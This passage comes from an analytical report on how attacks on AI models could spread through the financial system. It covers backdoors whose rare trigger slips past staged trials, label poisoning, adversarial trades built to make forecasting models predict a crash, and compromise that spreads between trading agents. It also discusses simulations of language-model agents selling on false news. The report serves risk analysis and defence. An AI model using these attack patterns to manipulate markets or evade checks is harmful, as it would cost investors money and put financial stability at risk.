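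Saha and colleagues recommend digital signatures for models. A valid signature confirms that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. A bank that checked the signature against the right publisher's key would detect a model that someone had replaced in a repository. The check would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had unknowingly trained into the model, or stop an attacker who had stolen the signing key.

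An inventory lists the models, datasets and software in each of a bank's systems. It can save days after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. Tech Jack Solutions' first advice after the malicious upload was to find every computer where the package had been installed, isolate those machines and replace any credentials they could reach. A bank without an inventory would first have to search its systems for the package.

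In a staged update, a bank gives a new model a small share of the work while the old one does the rest, and can then compare their decisions. This should catch poisoning that damages the whole model, but a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. If the trigger occurs by chance in one payment in a million, a trial on 10,000 payments has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until the trial is over to use it.

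Delaying updates to ordinary software gives other people time to discover a malicious version, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. It is quick, but the earlier version may already contain some of the poison. In the fraud example, going back from month 4 to month 3 would make the bank block the payments again, but the score would be exactly 50%, and one more false label would undo the repair at the next retraining. The bank would have to find out when the false labels began, remove them and retrain from clean records. Rollback also can't recover stolen data or make stolen passwords safe to use. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank can roll back only if the supplier still offers the older version, so it needs to settle that in its contract beforehand.

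## Why one attack could reach many financial firms at once

An attack on a bank's model becomes a wider problem if other firms depend on the same thing. This common exposure takes several forms, and each gives an attacker different opportunities:

- Same supplier: firms rent computing power or AI services from one company, though not necessarily the same model. An attacker who takes the supplier offline stops the service for every customer. An attacker who alters one customer's model may not affect the others at all.
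- Same model: firms use copies of one model, which have the same weaknesses. But the firms may give it different instructions and data, so one malicious input won't necessarily lead to the same decision everywhere.
- Same data: firms with different models read one price feed, credit database or news service. A false entry reaches them all, but they may react to it differently.
- Similar behaviour: firms build their own models and share no supplier, but the models have learned the same patterns. Transferability may then let an attacker deceive several of them with one input.

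Similar behaviour is the hardest form to detect, because a bank can list its suppliers but can't inspect its rivals' models. It also needs a different remedy, because a second supplier helps in an outage but not if its model makes the same mistake as the first supplier's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the danger of agents that behave alike from the danger of depending on a few cloud and model providers.

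Some attempts to put common exposure into a formula miss this difference. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on generative AI in American banks, describes how closely the AI-driven decisions of two banks move together as

correlation = baseline + δ × supplier overlap

if both banks use generative AI. The baseline reflects things that affect every bank, such as interest rates. Supplier overlap runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the extra correlation that comes from sharing suppliers. If the baseline were 0.3 and δ were 0.2, two banks with half their suppliers in common would have a correlation of 0.4. The formula assumes that δ is positive, and it adds nothing for banks that have no supplier in common but whose models have learned to act alike.

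### Ten separate risks and one shared risk

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance that their AI system will fail this year. The failures could be independent, or all ten firms could use the same system, with a 1% chance that it fails for all of them at once.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
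| Chance that three or more fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.000000000000000001% | 1% |

The chance that all ten independent systems fail is 0.01 to the tenth power. Each firm faces the same risk whether the systems are independent or shared, so only someone responsible for all ten firms would see the difference. A firm that looks only at its own risk has no reason to avoid the shared system and might even prefer it, since a large supplier may be more reliable than anything the firm could build.

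Real firms fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If a tenth of each firm's 1% risk came from a shared cause, all ten would fail together with a probability of about 0.1%, or once in a thousand years. If their systems were independent, this would practically never happen.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Three companies provide most of the world's rented computing power. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites 2025 estimates that give Amazon about 30% of the global cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 13%. Nvidia had about 92% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

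These figures are shares of the whole market, not of the financial sector, and they relate to different dangers. Customers of a cloud service may lose their models within seconds if it stops. If Nvidia stopped delivering chips, banks would have months to adapt because the chips already in data centres would keep working. A flaw in the chips or their software could affect those already in use, so banks might not have that time.

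The figures for finance are older and come from the 2024 British survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. This suggests that firms were more likely to share a cloud than a model. But the survey counted how often firms named a supplier, not how much they depended on it, and two banks that name the same supplier may use different models.

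The concentration has economic causes that are unlikely to go away. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out that AI companies need computing power, skilled people and data, all of which are scarce. A company that already has them can serve another customer at little cost, while a newcomer has to pay for them before it has any revenue. In their ESRB report, Cecchetti and colleagues also attribute the concentration to network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

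### A real test: the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. The incident involved no attacker and no deceived or corrupted AI model, but it was a good test of how far one supplier's mistake can spread.

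Microsoft estimated that the outage crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The share of large companies affected was much higher, because large companies are the main buyers of this kind of software. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost them $5.4 billion, including about $1.15 billion for banks. A supplier whose software runs on a small share of all computers can therefore still disrupt many important firms.

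Finance coped fairly well, and the disruption was costly but minor by the standard of systemic risk. Some bank employees could not log in, and some customers had trouble reaching their accounts. The London Stock Exchange's service for publishing company announcements went down, but its share trading continued, and American stock exchanges opened as usual.

An attacker might do more damage than the CrowdStrike outage did. CrowdStrike's fault was obvious within minutes, and the company knew the cause and helped its customers repair it. An attacker could choose a change that was harder to notice, such as slightly wrong risk scores, and could also choose the day. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that a cyberattack becomes systemic only through a "double coincidence", when it hits a financial system already under stress. His examples of such days are 1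 October 2008, shortly after Lehman failed, and 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing into cash because of Covid. The CrowdStrike outage did not test this argument because it happened in July 2024, a calm month.

### Why firms run when others run

An attack can affect firms it doesn't deceive if the first firms to react give the rest a reason to follow. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024, revised July 2025), Danielsson and Uthemann study this problem with a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do.

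Each investor in the model either runs, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or stays. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches the system's resilience, θ. When θ is 0.3, a run by 30% of investors is enough. An investor who runs gains and loses nothing. An investor who stays pays a cost c either way and receives b only if there is no crisis. If b is 10 and c is 4, staying earns 6 without a crisis and loses 4 in one, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is above 40%.

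Investors don't know exactly how resilient the system is, and they don't know what the others will do. An investor who is right on the edge between running and staying treats every possible share of runners, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that fewer than θ will run is then θ itself, and the tipping point is where

b × θ = c, so θ* = c / b = 0.4

Below this point investors run, even though the system might have survived. A system with a resilience of 0.35, for instance, could cope if 30% of investors left. But each investor who expects the others to leave has good reason to leave too, which economists call a strategic complementarity.

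Danielsson and Uthemann then add AI investors, which differ from human ones in three ways.

AI investors have more precise information, which makes their behaviour more abrupt without moving the tipping point. When human investors have only a vague idea of the system's resilience, some run too early and others too late. If investors can all measure it almost exactly, they stay invested when it is just above 0.4 and all run when it is just below. Better information therefore prevents some needless selling but also makes a real run more complete.

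They also rely more on common data. If public information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the model can have two outcomes for the same level of resilience. Either everyone stays or everyone runs, because each investor expects the others to do the same. The public information can tip investors from one outcome to the other.

Finally, they are faster. The model represents this by assuming that AI investors always get out when they try, while humans succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the tipping point becomes

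θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Suppose human investors who try to withdraw their money succeed half the time. The tipping point is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 when half the investors are AI, and 0.4 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe in the all-human market but not in the other two, because more of the investors who try to withdraw would succeed.

The three differences are assumptions, and nobody has measured p, μ or θ for a real market. The investors choose only once, between two actions, and the model doesn't include how long events take. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is plausible for a fast market, but the claim comes from their discussion of AI, not from their equations. The formula for the tipping point also leaves out central bank lending to stop a run.

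The model also has no attacker, since the only errors in its public information are random. Danielsson and Uthemann write that even a small, coordinated amount of misinformation could push beliefs past the tipping point and start a crisis, but the model can't show how large a lie would have to be or how many investors would have to believe it. If investors knew that somebody might be lying, they would probably trust public information less, which could weaken the attack. The model does give a reason to think that timing matters, because a small push can do much more when resilience is already close to the tipping point.

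### Do AI traders really act alike?

The best direct evidence on herding, where investors all move the same way, comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the kind of AI. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play investors in a fund. Each could leave with a small, certain payment or stay for a larger one that it might lose. Staying was riskier when the economy was weak or when many others left.

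Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to pay. These agents all left the fund, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive everyone leaving. They did so because each time a fund failed during training, they lowered the value they gave to staying. They then stayed less often and had fewer chances to discover that staying usually paid.

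Agents built on language models never left when the economy was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, identical agents with the same instructions disagreed about what the others would do, so the same model does not always produce the same decision.

Anand and colleagues then gave each language-model agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. The agents' decisions became more alike, even though their information differed, because each agent now had a reason to choose one action over the other. Separate data may therefore do little to reduce herding if all of it describes the same economy. The Q-learning agents ignored the new information and kept leaving.

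In a laboratory-style experiment, Hansen and Lee also found that language models herded less than people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). They gave the models the kind of trading task that earlier researchers had given to people, and the models relied mainly on their own information. However, the models could be made to herd by instructing them to maximise profit, as a trading firm probably would.

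Other researchers are more worried. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tested language models as traders, told Risk.net that they trade in very strange and correlated ways, which could amplify market moves and help create bubbles (*AIを活用した取引によるシステミック・リスクを警告する学者たち*). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of academic designs for trading agents, repeats a claim from earlier work that such agents inherit and amplify herding.

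None of these experiments used the systems of real trading firms. Q-learning is a simple method, and a firm that tested such a program would surely notice that it always sold. The experiments on herding also didn't include an attacker. Language models made different choices when there was no good reason to prefer one action, and a convincing false story might provide such a reason. Wang and Saxena's results with false news suggest this, but they tested one trading system at a time.

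Real firms are also likely to differ more than simulated ones. Suppose several models correctly predict that a share will fall by 2% today. A day trader sells, but a pension fund that plans to hold the share for twenty years does nothing, and a fund that must copy an index isn't allowed to sell. A value investor may buy if the price falls far enough. Firms also use private data, predict over different periods and have different limits on losses. These differences make it harder for one false signal to move them together.

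These differences can shrink in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that firms try to maximise profit in normal times but put survival first when they are in danger, which leads most of them to sell what they can and hold cash. Limits that protect each firm can also make firms act alike. If ten funds all have to sell when prices swing too much, a large swing will make all ten sell, whatever their models predict.

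Something like this happened in August 2007, before modern AI. Over a few days, several American funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily at the same time, while the market as a whole barely moved. Khandani and Lo later reconstructed the episode and concluded that one or more funds had probably sold a large portfolio quickly, and that this had hurt others holding similar shares. The funds had built their models separately and kept them secret. Nobody had attacked the funds, but the episode is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that separately built models can expose firms to the same losses.

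### A shared model as a target

Unlike an accident, an attacker can target a shared model because many firms use it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze mathematically when an attacker would prefer to target a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many firms build their agents, rather than a single firm. Both work for the US central bank, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

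In simplified form, suppose that N firms use the model and that disrupting each one is worth h to the attacker. Attacking the model costs C, including the risk of punishment. Attacking one firm on its own is worth v and costs c. The attacker prefers the shared model when

N × h − C > v − c

which means that N has to exceed

N* = (C − c + v) / h

If h and v are both 2, C is 50 and c is 1, the threshold is 25.5, so the shared model becomes the better target once 26 firms use it. If better security raised C to 80, the number of firms needed would rise to 41. These numbers are invented. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their own numbers as illustrative, and they have not fitted their model to real attacks or markets.

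They then let the attacker decide how much effort to make, and the chance of an attack rises in proportion to the number of firms sharing the model, up to 100%. If a model shared by ten firms has a 1% risk of attack, one shared by twenty would have a 2% risk. The average number of firms hit would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Doubling the number of users would therefore quadruple the expected damage from attacks, but only double the expected damage from accidents.

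The result assumes that the prize grows with every new user and that the cost of the attack does not. The second assumption is open to doubt, because a supplier with more customers has more money to spend on security, and its customers and regulators have more reason to insist on it. If each new user raised the cost of an attack by as much as it raised the prize, growth alone would never make the model a better target. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and Hugging Face's breach showed that a leading supplier can have several.

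Most attackers also want money rather than disruption. A thief may earn more from an easy target that nobody investigates than from a famous one that brings in police from several countries. Nagaraj and Lee accept this but answer that the worst losses would come from the few attackers, such as hostile states, who want to cause damage and care little about the cost. Past cyberattacks, mostly carried out by criminals, would then be weak evidence about the worst case. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a long record without such an attack would also fit it.

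Firms that use the same AI system to detect attacks share another vulnerability. Nagaraj and Lee note that the detectors would have the same blind spots, so an attack that got past one would probably get past the others.

### When an attack spreads from firm to firm

Firms don't have to share a model for one attack to reach them all. If their agents exchange messages or use each other's services, a compromised agent may be able to compromise others. Nagaraj and Lee treat this much like an epidemic. Let β be the average number of further agents that each compromised agent reaches. When β is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching a few. When β is above 1, it can spread to a large share S of the network, where

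S = 1 − e^(−βS)

With β at 1.5, S is about 58%, and with β at 2 it is about 80%. The change near 1 matters because an attacker may be able to push β past that point. If β is normally 0.8, an attack needs to be only 25% more contagious to reach 1. The equation assumes that agents are connected roughly at random, which banks are not, and nobody has measured β for financial agents.

Dividing the network into separate parts limits the damage. If ten equal parts can't communicate, an attack that starts in one of them reaches at most a tenth of S. But an attacker who can start in all ten can reach all of S. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that the parts also need separate passwords, access systems and software suppliers, because otherwise one stolen credential or altered update could let the attacker into every part at once.

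## Could an attack on trading models crash a stock market?

Researchers have changed models' forecasts and agents' decisions in experiments, but none of those experiments took place in a live market, where orders move prices and other traders respond. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attack could cause a crash. In its scenario, small but genuine trades make forecasting models predict a steep fall in the market, and the models' users then cause the fall by selling. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test the attack on a real or simulated market.

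### From small trades to a self-fulfilling forecast

The argument has six premises:

1. Many investment firms base decisions on forecasting models, and some let a program trade on the forecast directly.
2. Small changes to a few of a model's inputs can make it confidently predict a steep fall.
3. An attacker can make those changes in the real market by buying and selling shares.
4. Firms' private models will make the same mistake as a model the attacker has built, because they all learned from similar public data.
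5. Enough firms will sell to push prices down, and the fall will lead to more selling.
6. Other investors may not buy quickly enough to reverse the fall, because they won't recognise it as the result of an attack.

Hofweber and colleagues compare the attacker's trades to glasses that researchers made to fool face-recognition software. The coloured pattern on the glasses led the software to identify a male wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich. The glasses covered only a small part of his face, and they were a real object in front of the camera rather than an edit to the picture. Real trades could similarly alter a small part of the data that forecasting models receive, without anyone breaking into a data feed.

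The premise about private models depends on transferability. Hofweber and colleagues attribute this to fragile patterns that models learn from their data, which a small change can disrupt. If they are right, a firm could not remove the weakness just by choosing a different kind of model.

The attack would also be hard to recognise. A firm can usually detect a model's error by comparing the forecast with what happened, but here the model predicts a fall and prices do fall, so its record looks better than before. The attacker's trades could be small and come from several accounts, and few people would think to look for such an attack. Investors might conclude that prices had fallen for a good reason and let them stay low.

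Hofweber and colleagues say the attack's chance of success is hard to estimate, but they argue that researchers have already shown most of the steps to be possible in principle. However, the evidence for each step comes from a different experiment. Nehemya and colleagues altered a data feed without trading, while Goldblum and colleagues placed simulated orders to distort forecasts made only ten seconds ahead. Neither team tried to produce a confident forecast of a market-wide crash or tested whether a model's users would sell enough to cause one.

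### Would enough firms sell?

The attacker first has to change the models' output, and other traders may interfere. A set of price changes that misleads a model at one moment may stop working when news arrives or somebody else buys the same shares. Hofweber and colleagues say that many sets of changes could work, so the attacker could adapt as prices move, but that to their knowledge nobody has studied this adequately. Adapting would cost more money and leave more trades for investigators to examine.

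The models then have to react alike. Hofweber and colleagues point to transferability, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on others, but the evidence for it comes from researchers' own models, which had more in common than rival firms' models probably do. In tests of language models, whether the models reacted alike depended on the false report. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three models the false reports of explosions at the White House in 2013 and near the Pentagon in 2023. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in at least 90% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed. But all three sold everything in every trial when given a fake press release that had briefly cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 2000.

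For an attack to crash the market, a forecast must also become an order before anyone checks it. Many firms use forecasts alongside risk limits and people's judgement. Hofweber and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but they point out that some programs trade without human approval, and that this may be the only option in high-frequency trading. But high-frequency traders usually hold few shares for long, so they have little to sell. Pension funds and index funds own far more, but they rarely sell because of a short-term forecast.

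Finally, the selling has to feed on itself. Suppose the first sales lower prices by d, and each 1% fall leads to enough new selling to lower prices by another g%. If g is below 1, the total fall is

d + dg + dg² + … = d / (1 − g)

If each fall in prices causes a further fall g times as large, a first fall of 0.5% grows to a total of 1% when g is 0.5 and 5% when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, prices keep falling until somebody changes their behaviour. Investors buying at lower prices reduce g, while investors who are forced to sell raise it. Hofweber and colleagues do not estimate g, although their conclusion depends on it.

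The paper argues that investors might not try to reverse the fall, because they would not know an attack had caused it. It accepts that nobody can predict how long the fall would last. But investors who believe a company is worth more than its share price have reason to buy, even if they don't know why the shares became cheap.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The US stock market's fall on 6 May 2010 is a partial test of this argument. Worries about European government debt had already pushed the main share indices down by more than 4% that day. The indices then fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published an official report on these events that September.

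At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

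Heavy trading hid a lack of buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems stopped trading when they detected unusual price movements, so staff could check what was happening. This protected the firms but removed buyers from the market. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading at normal prices again.

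The episode supports the claim that automated trading can make prices fall much further after one large sale. It also weakens the claim that investors must recognise the cause before they buy, because prices recovered in minutes, nearly five months before the official explanation appeared.

Markets do not always recover quickly. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, partly because large investors used programs that sold more as prices fell. The index took more than a year to recover that loss.

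### How much could AI agents sell?

The number of agents that react alike, and the money they control, give a first idea of scale. In Wang and Saxena's tests of false news, each successful item of good news led an agent to buy about $16,000 of shares. Suppose bad news made each agent sell the same amount. With N agents, the total would be

N × $16,000

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a report by Robinhood that its customers had more than 150,000 agent-operated accounts by September 2026. If 150,000 accounts each sold $16,000 of shares, the total would be $2.4 billion. That is about 0.4% of the roughly $600 billion of US shares traded on an average day in 2024. Daily trading has grown since then, so the percentage would now be smaller.

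A common rule of thumb for price impact is

price move ≈ typical daily move × √(value of orders / value of a day's trading)

If the whole market typically moves 1% in a day, the rule gives these results:

| Agents selling | Combined orders | Share of a day's trading | Estimated fall in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $16 million | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | $160 million | 0.03% | 0.02% |
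| 150,000 | $2.4 billion | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | $16 billion | 2.7% | 0.16% |

Even a million agents would barely move the market by themselves. For a first fall of 0.06% to grow to 7%, the level at which American exchanges halt all trading, g would have to be about 0.99.

One company's shares are much easier to move. If a share trades $100 million a day and typically moves 3%, the rule suggests that 1,000 agents selling $16 million would lower its price by

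3% × √(16 / 100) = 1.2%

Hofweber and colleagues also think an attack on a single company would be easier and more likely than one on the whole market, partly because an attacker could profit by betting against the company's shares.

The rule describes normal markets, and the flash crash was far larger than it would have predicted. In 2010, trading in the futures contract was worth more than $100 billion a day. Even with a typical daily move of 1.5%, the rule puts the effect of a $4.1 billion sale at only about

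1.5% × √(4.1 / 100) = 0.3%

Prices actually fell 5–6%. Other investors were selling too, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how inaccurate the rule can be when buyers withdraw. Wang and Saxena's own rough estimate of about $10 of trading cost per agent has a similar weakness. They note that the effect would grow faster than the number of agents if the orders arrived within a few seconds.

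The table also leaves out the trading models of large firms, which control far more money than individuals' agents do. Nobody has published how much of that money would be traded on the same forecast. On the other hand, the table assumes that every agent sees the false news, believes it, owns enough shares and sells at once. Real customers may also give their agents much more or less money than the researchers did.

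### A crash in a simulated market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena estimated how many agents it would take to crash the price of one thinly traded share. They first told each of the three language models that it owned 300 shares, whereas most of the agents in their other tests owned none. After a false report that the SEC was investigating the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

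The researchers then let simulated agents make these decisions in an artificial market for an hour. The share was worth $100, and "value traders" bought when its price was lower and sold when it was higher. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. The false headline alone lowered the price by only 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of simulations with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all of them with 300. Together, 200 agents owned only $6 million of shares.

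In one simulation with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The recovery follows from the simulation's design, because its value traders always know the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. In a real panic, investors would be less certain what a share is worth.

When value traders bought and sold twice as much, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of simulations, but 600 caused one in 97%. Spreading out the orders therefore raised the number of agents needed without removing the danger.

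The simulation also gives some evidence that a falling price can cause more selling. In a test without false news, the researchers added a large sale that lowered the price by 9.2%. Four hundred DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, because they tended to sell when they were losing money. Luna agents did not react to price changes alone, so the fall stayed at 9.2%. The size of this effect therefore depends heavily on which model investors use.

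Wang and Saxena tested markets up to ten times deeper, where it took up to ten times as much selling to move the price by the same amount. The number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents, equal to 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, if all of them owned the same share and used the same model.

Extending this result to the whole stock market is far more speculative. The sale behind the simulated 9.2% fall was worth about $22 million, and the futures sale of May 2010 was about 190 times larger. If the number of agents needed grew in the same proportion, crashing a market as fragile as the one in May 2010 would take around 56,000 agents selling $1.7 billion within minutes. American shares are now worth several times as much, so a crash today would probably take several times as many agents. Under the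 rule of thumb, selling $1.7 billion would lower today's market by only 0.05%. The estimates differ so widely because the simulation has a limited supply of buyers, while the rule assumes a market that works normally.

An attack could also reduce the number of buyers. Nagaraj and Lee describe a case in which trading agents built on one model all withdraw their offers to buy at once, without selling anything. They point out that adding more agents built on the same model would not spread this risk.

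### What trading halts can and cannot stop

American exchanges have two main kinds of circuit breaker, one of which covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it can stop again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts give people time to check the news, find money and decide whether to buy. Exchanges used them on four days in March 2020, when the Covid pandemic caused heavy selling.

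The other kind, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. For most large companies, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced this rule after the flash crash, mainly to prevent trades at absurd prices.

Limit Up-Limit Down can miss a slower fall because the average falls along with the price. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena added the rule to their simulated market and ran the false headline 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents. The rule never paused trading, although prices typically fell by more than 5%.

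Halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders found it harder to value funds that held paused shares. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped.

Controls inside trading firms can react earlier. When Wang and Saxena made their simulated agents stop placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, the average drop caused by the false headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A separate rule triggered the pause without using a language model, so the agents did not have to interpret the news first. The rule occasionally raised a false alarm in a calm market.

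The design of a loss limit also matters. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept agents from making the larger falls worse. With a limit that instead sold the agent's shares after the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulations, because each sale lowered the price and triggered more sales.

Firms could also protect the forecasts themselves. Hofweber and colleagues suggest slightly smoothing recent prices before a model uses them, which could remove the attacker's small changes. They expect this to make forecasts less accurate, since small price movements can contain real information.

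### When a price fall becomes a financial crisis

A crash that reverses within an hour can cost some investors a lot of money without threatening banks or payments. Even a long fall in stock prices doesn't have to cause a banking crisis. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002, but the American banking system kept working.

Danielsson and Uthemann trace every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: institutions have borrowed heavily, they try to save themselves under stress, and they can't see which of the others are in trouble. The last two weaknesses lead them to hoard cash and stop lending to each other.

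Borrowing can turn a price fall into forced sales. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans. Its lenders let it own shares worth up to five times its own money. If prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $90 million. It still owes $80 million, so only $10 million is its own. It can now own at most $50 million of shares, so it has to sell $40 million. If many funds are in this position, their sales lower prices again.

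How long prices stay low matters as much as how far they fall, because many lenders recalculate what a fund must repay once a day. A fall that reverses in 20 minutes may force few sales, but if prices stay low overnight, lenders may demand repayment the next morning.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), warns that extreme losses from a cyber incident could make it harder for firms to get funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. An attack could plausibly lead to a crisis this way, but the IMF is describing cyber incidents in general. A deceived trading model would have to cause unusually large or lasting losses to have these effects, unless lenders and funds were already in trouble.

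### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attack on an AI model causing a market crash. The nearest precedent is the case of Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom American authorities accused in 2015 of contributing to the flash crash. They said he had used a program to spoof the market with large sell orders. For part of the day of the crash, these orders made up at least a fifth of all offers to sell the S&P 500 futures contract. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing.

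How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. The official 2010 report did not mention him, and he had switched off the program minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The authorities also did not say that he had deceived machine-learning models. His case shows that false signals in the order book can mislead other traders, including automated ones, but it is weak evidence that such signals can cause a crash.

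*Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, an article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes a more direct claim. It says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025 that suggested "poisoning" attacks on their models. The article does not name the institutions or cite evidence, and it says that the details "remain confidential". No regulator or affected firm appears to have publicly confirmed the story. The article also describes altered data and market signals that distorted predictions, which could mean evasion rather than poisoning. The claim may be true, but without evidence it should not count as a documented attack, and the article does not say that the suspected attacks caused a crash.

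Criminals have targeted trading firms in other ways. In 2026 they used AI tools to impersonate employees and other trusted people in phone calls to hedge funds, according to Wealth Professional's *Wall Street cyberattacks put Canadian wealth firms on alert*. The callers wanted passwords and remote access and were not trying to deceive trading models. Two Sigma said it had stopped an attempt and found no sign that anyone had compromised its data or systems. Point72 told investors that it had faced an attack.

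The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that the danger is small. Firms may keep failed attacks secret, and individuals have only recently begun to let language models trade for them. A crash would be noticed, but investigators might not recognise that an attack had caused it, and they have not always found a single cause for sudden price falls. In October 2016 the British pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading, then recovered much of the loss. Central banks investigated and attributed the fall to a combination of factors, including the time of day and automated selling. They did not report an attack on a trading model.

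## Attacks on AI in payment systems, power grids and other critical infrastructure

An attack on AI could also harm the financial system by stopping a service that banks and markets need, even if it doesn't mislead any traders. Many of these services are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public health. The US government lists 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, communications, water and finance.

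Utilities run much of their equipment with operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical things such as valves, turbines and switches. Mistakes in these systems can be harder to undo than mistakes in a bank's records. A bank can often reverse a wrong payment, but a utility may wait more than a year to replace a damaged large transformer.

### Advising, detecting and controlling

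The harm an attacker can do depends on the model's role.

| Role of the AI | Example in payments | Example in electricity | What a successful attack could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Forecasts how much cash a bank will need today | Forecasts tomorrow's demand | Lead staff to a bad decision if they miss the error |
| Detects | Flags payments that look fraudulent | Flags failing equipment or false readings | Hide a real problem, or raise so many false alarms that staff ignore them |
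| Controls | Blocks or releases payments automatically | Adjusts equipment automatically | Cause a wrong action before anyone can step in |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the most detailed official account of these uses, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Close to the equipment, utilities mostly use models that make predictions from sensor data. They use language models mainly in their office networks, often on data copied from the control systems. Some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state.

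An attack on a model that only gives advice may still be dangerous, even though a person has to act on its output. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people come to depend on advice that is usually good, until they have no real alternative to accepting it and the AI in effect makes the decision. CISA is also concerned that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

The harm from an error in a fault-detection model depends on whether the model reports a false fault or misses a real one. In a fictional example from CISA, a utility uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is that the utility will replace parts too early. That would waste money, but an attacker who made a worn generator look healthy could cause a breakdown.

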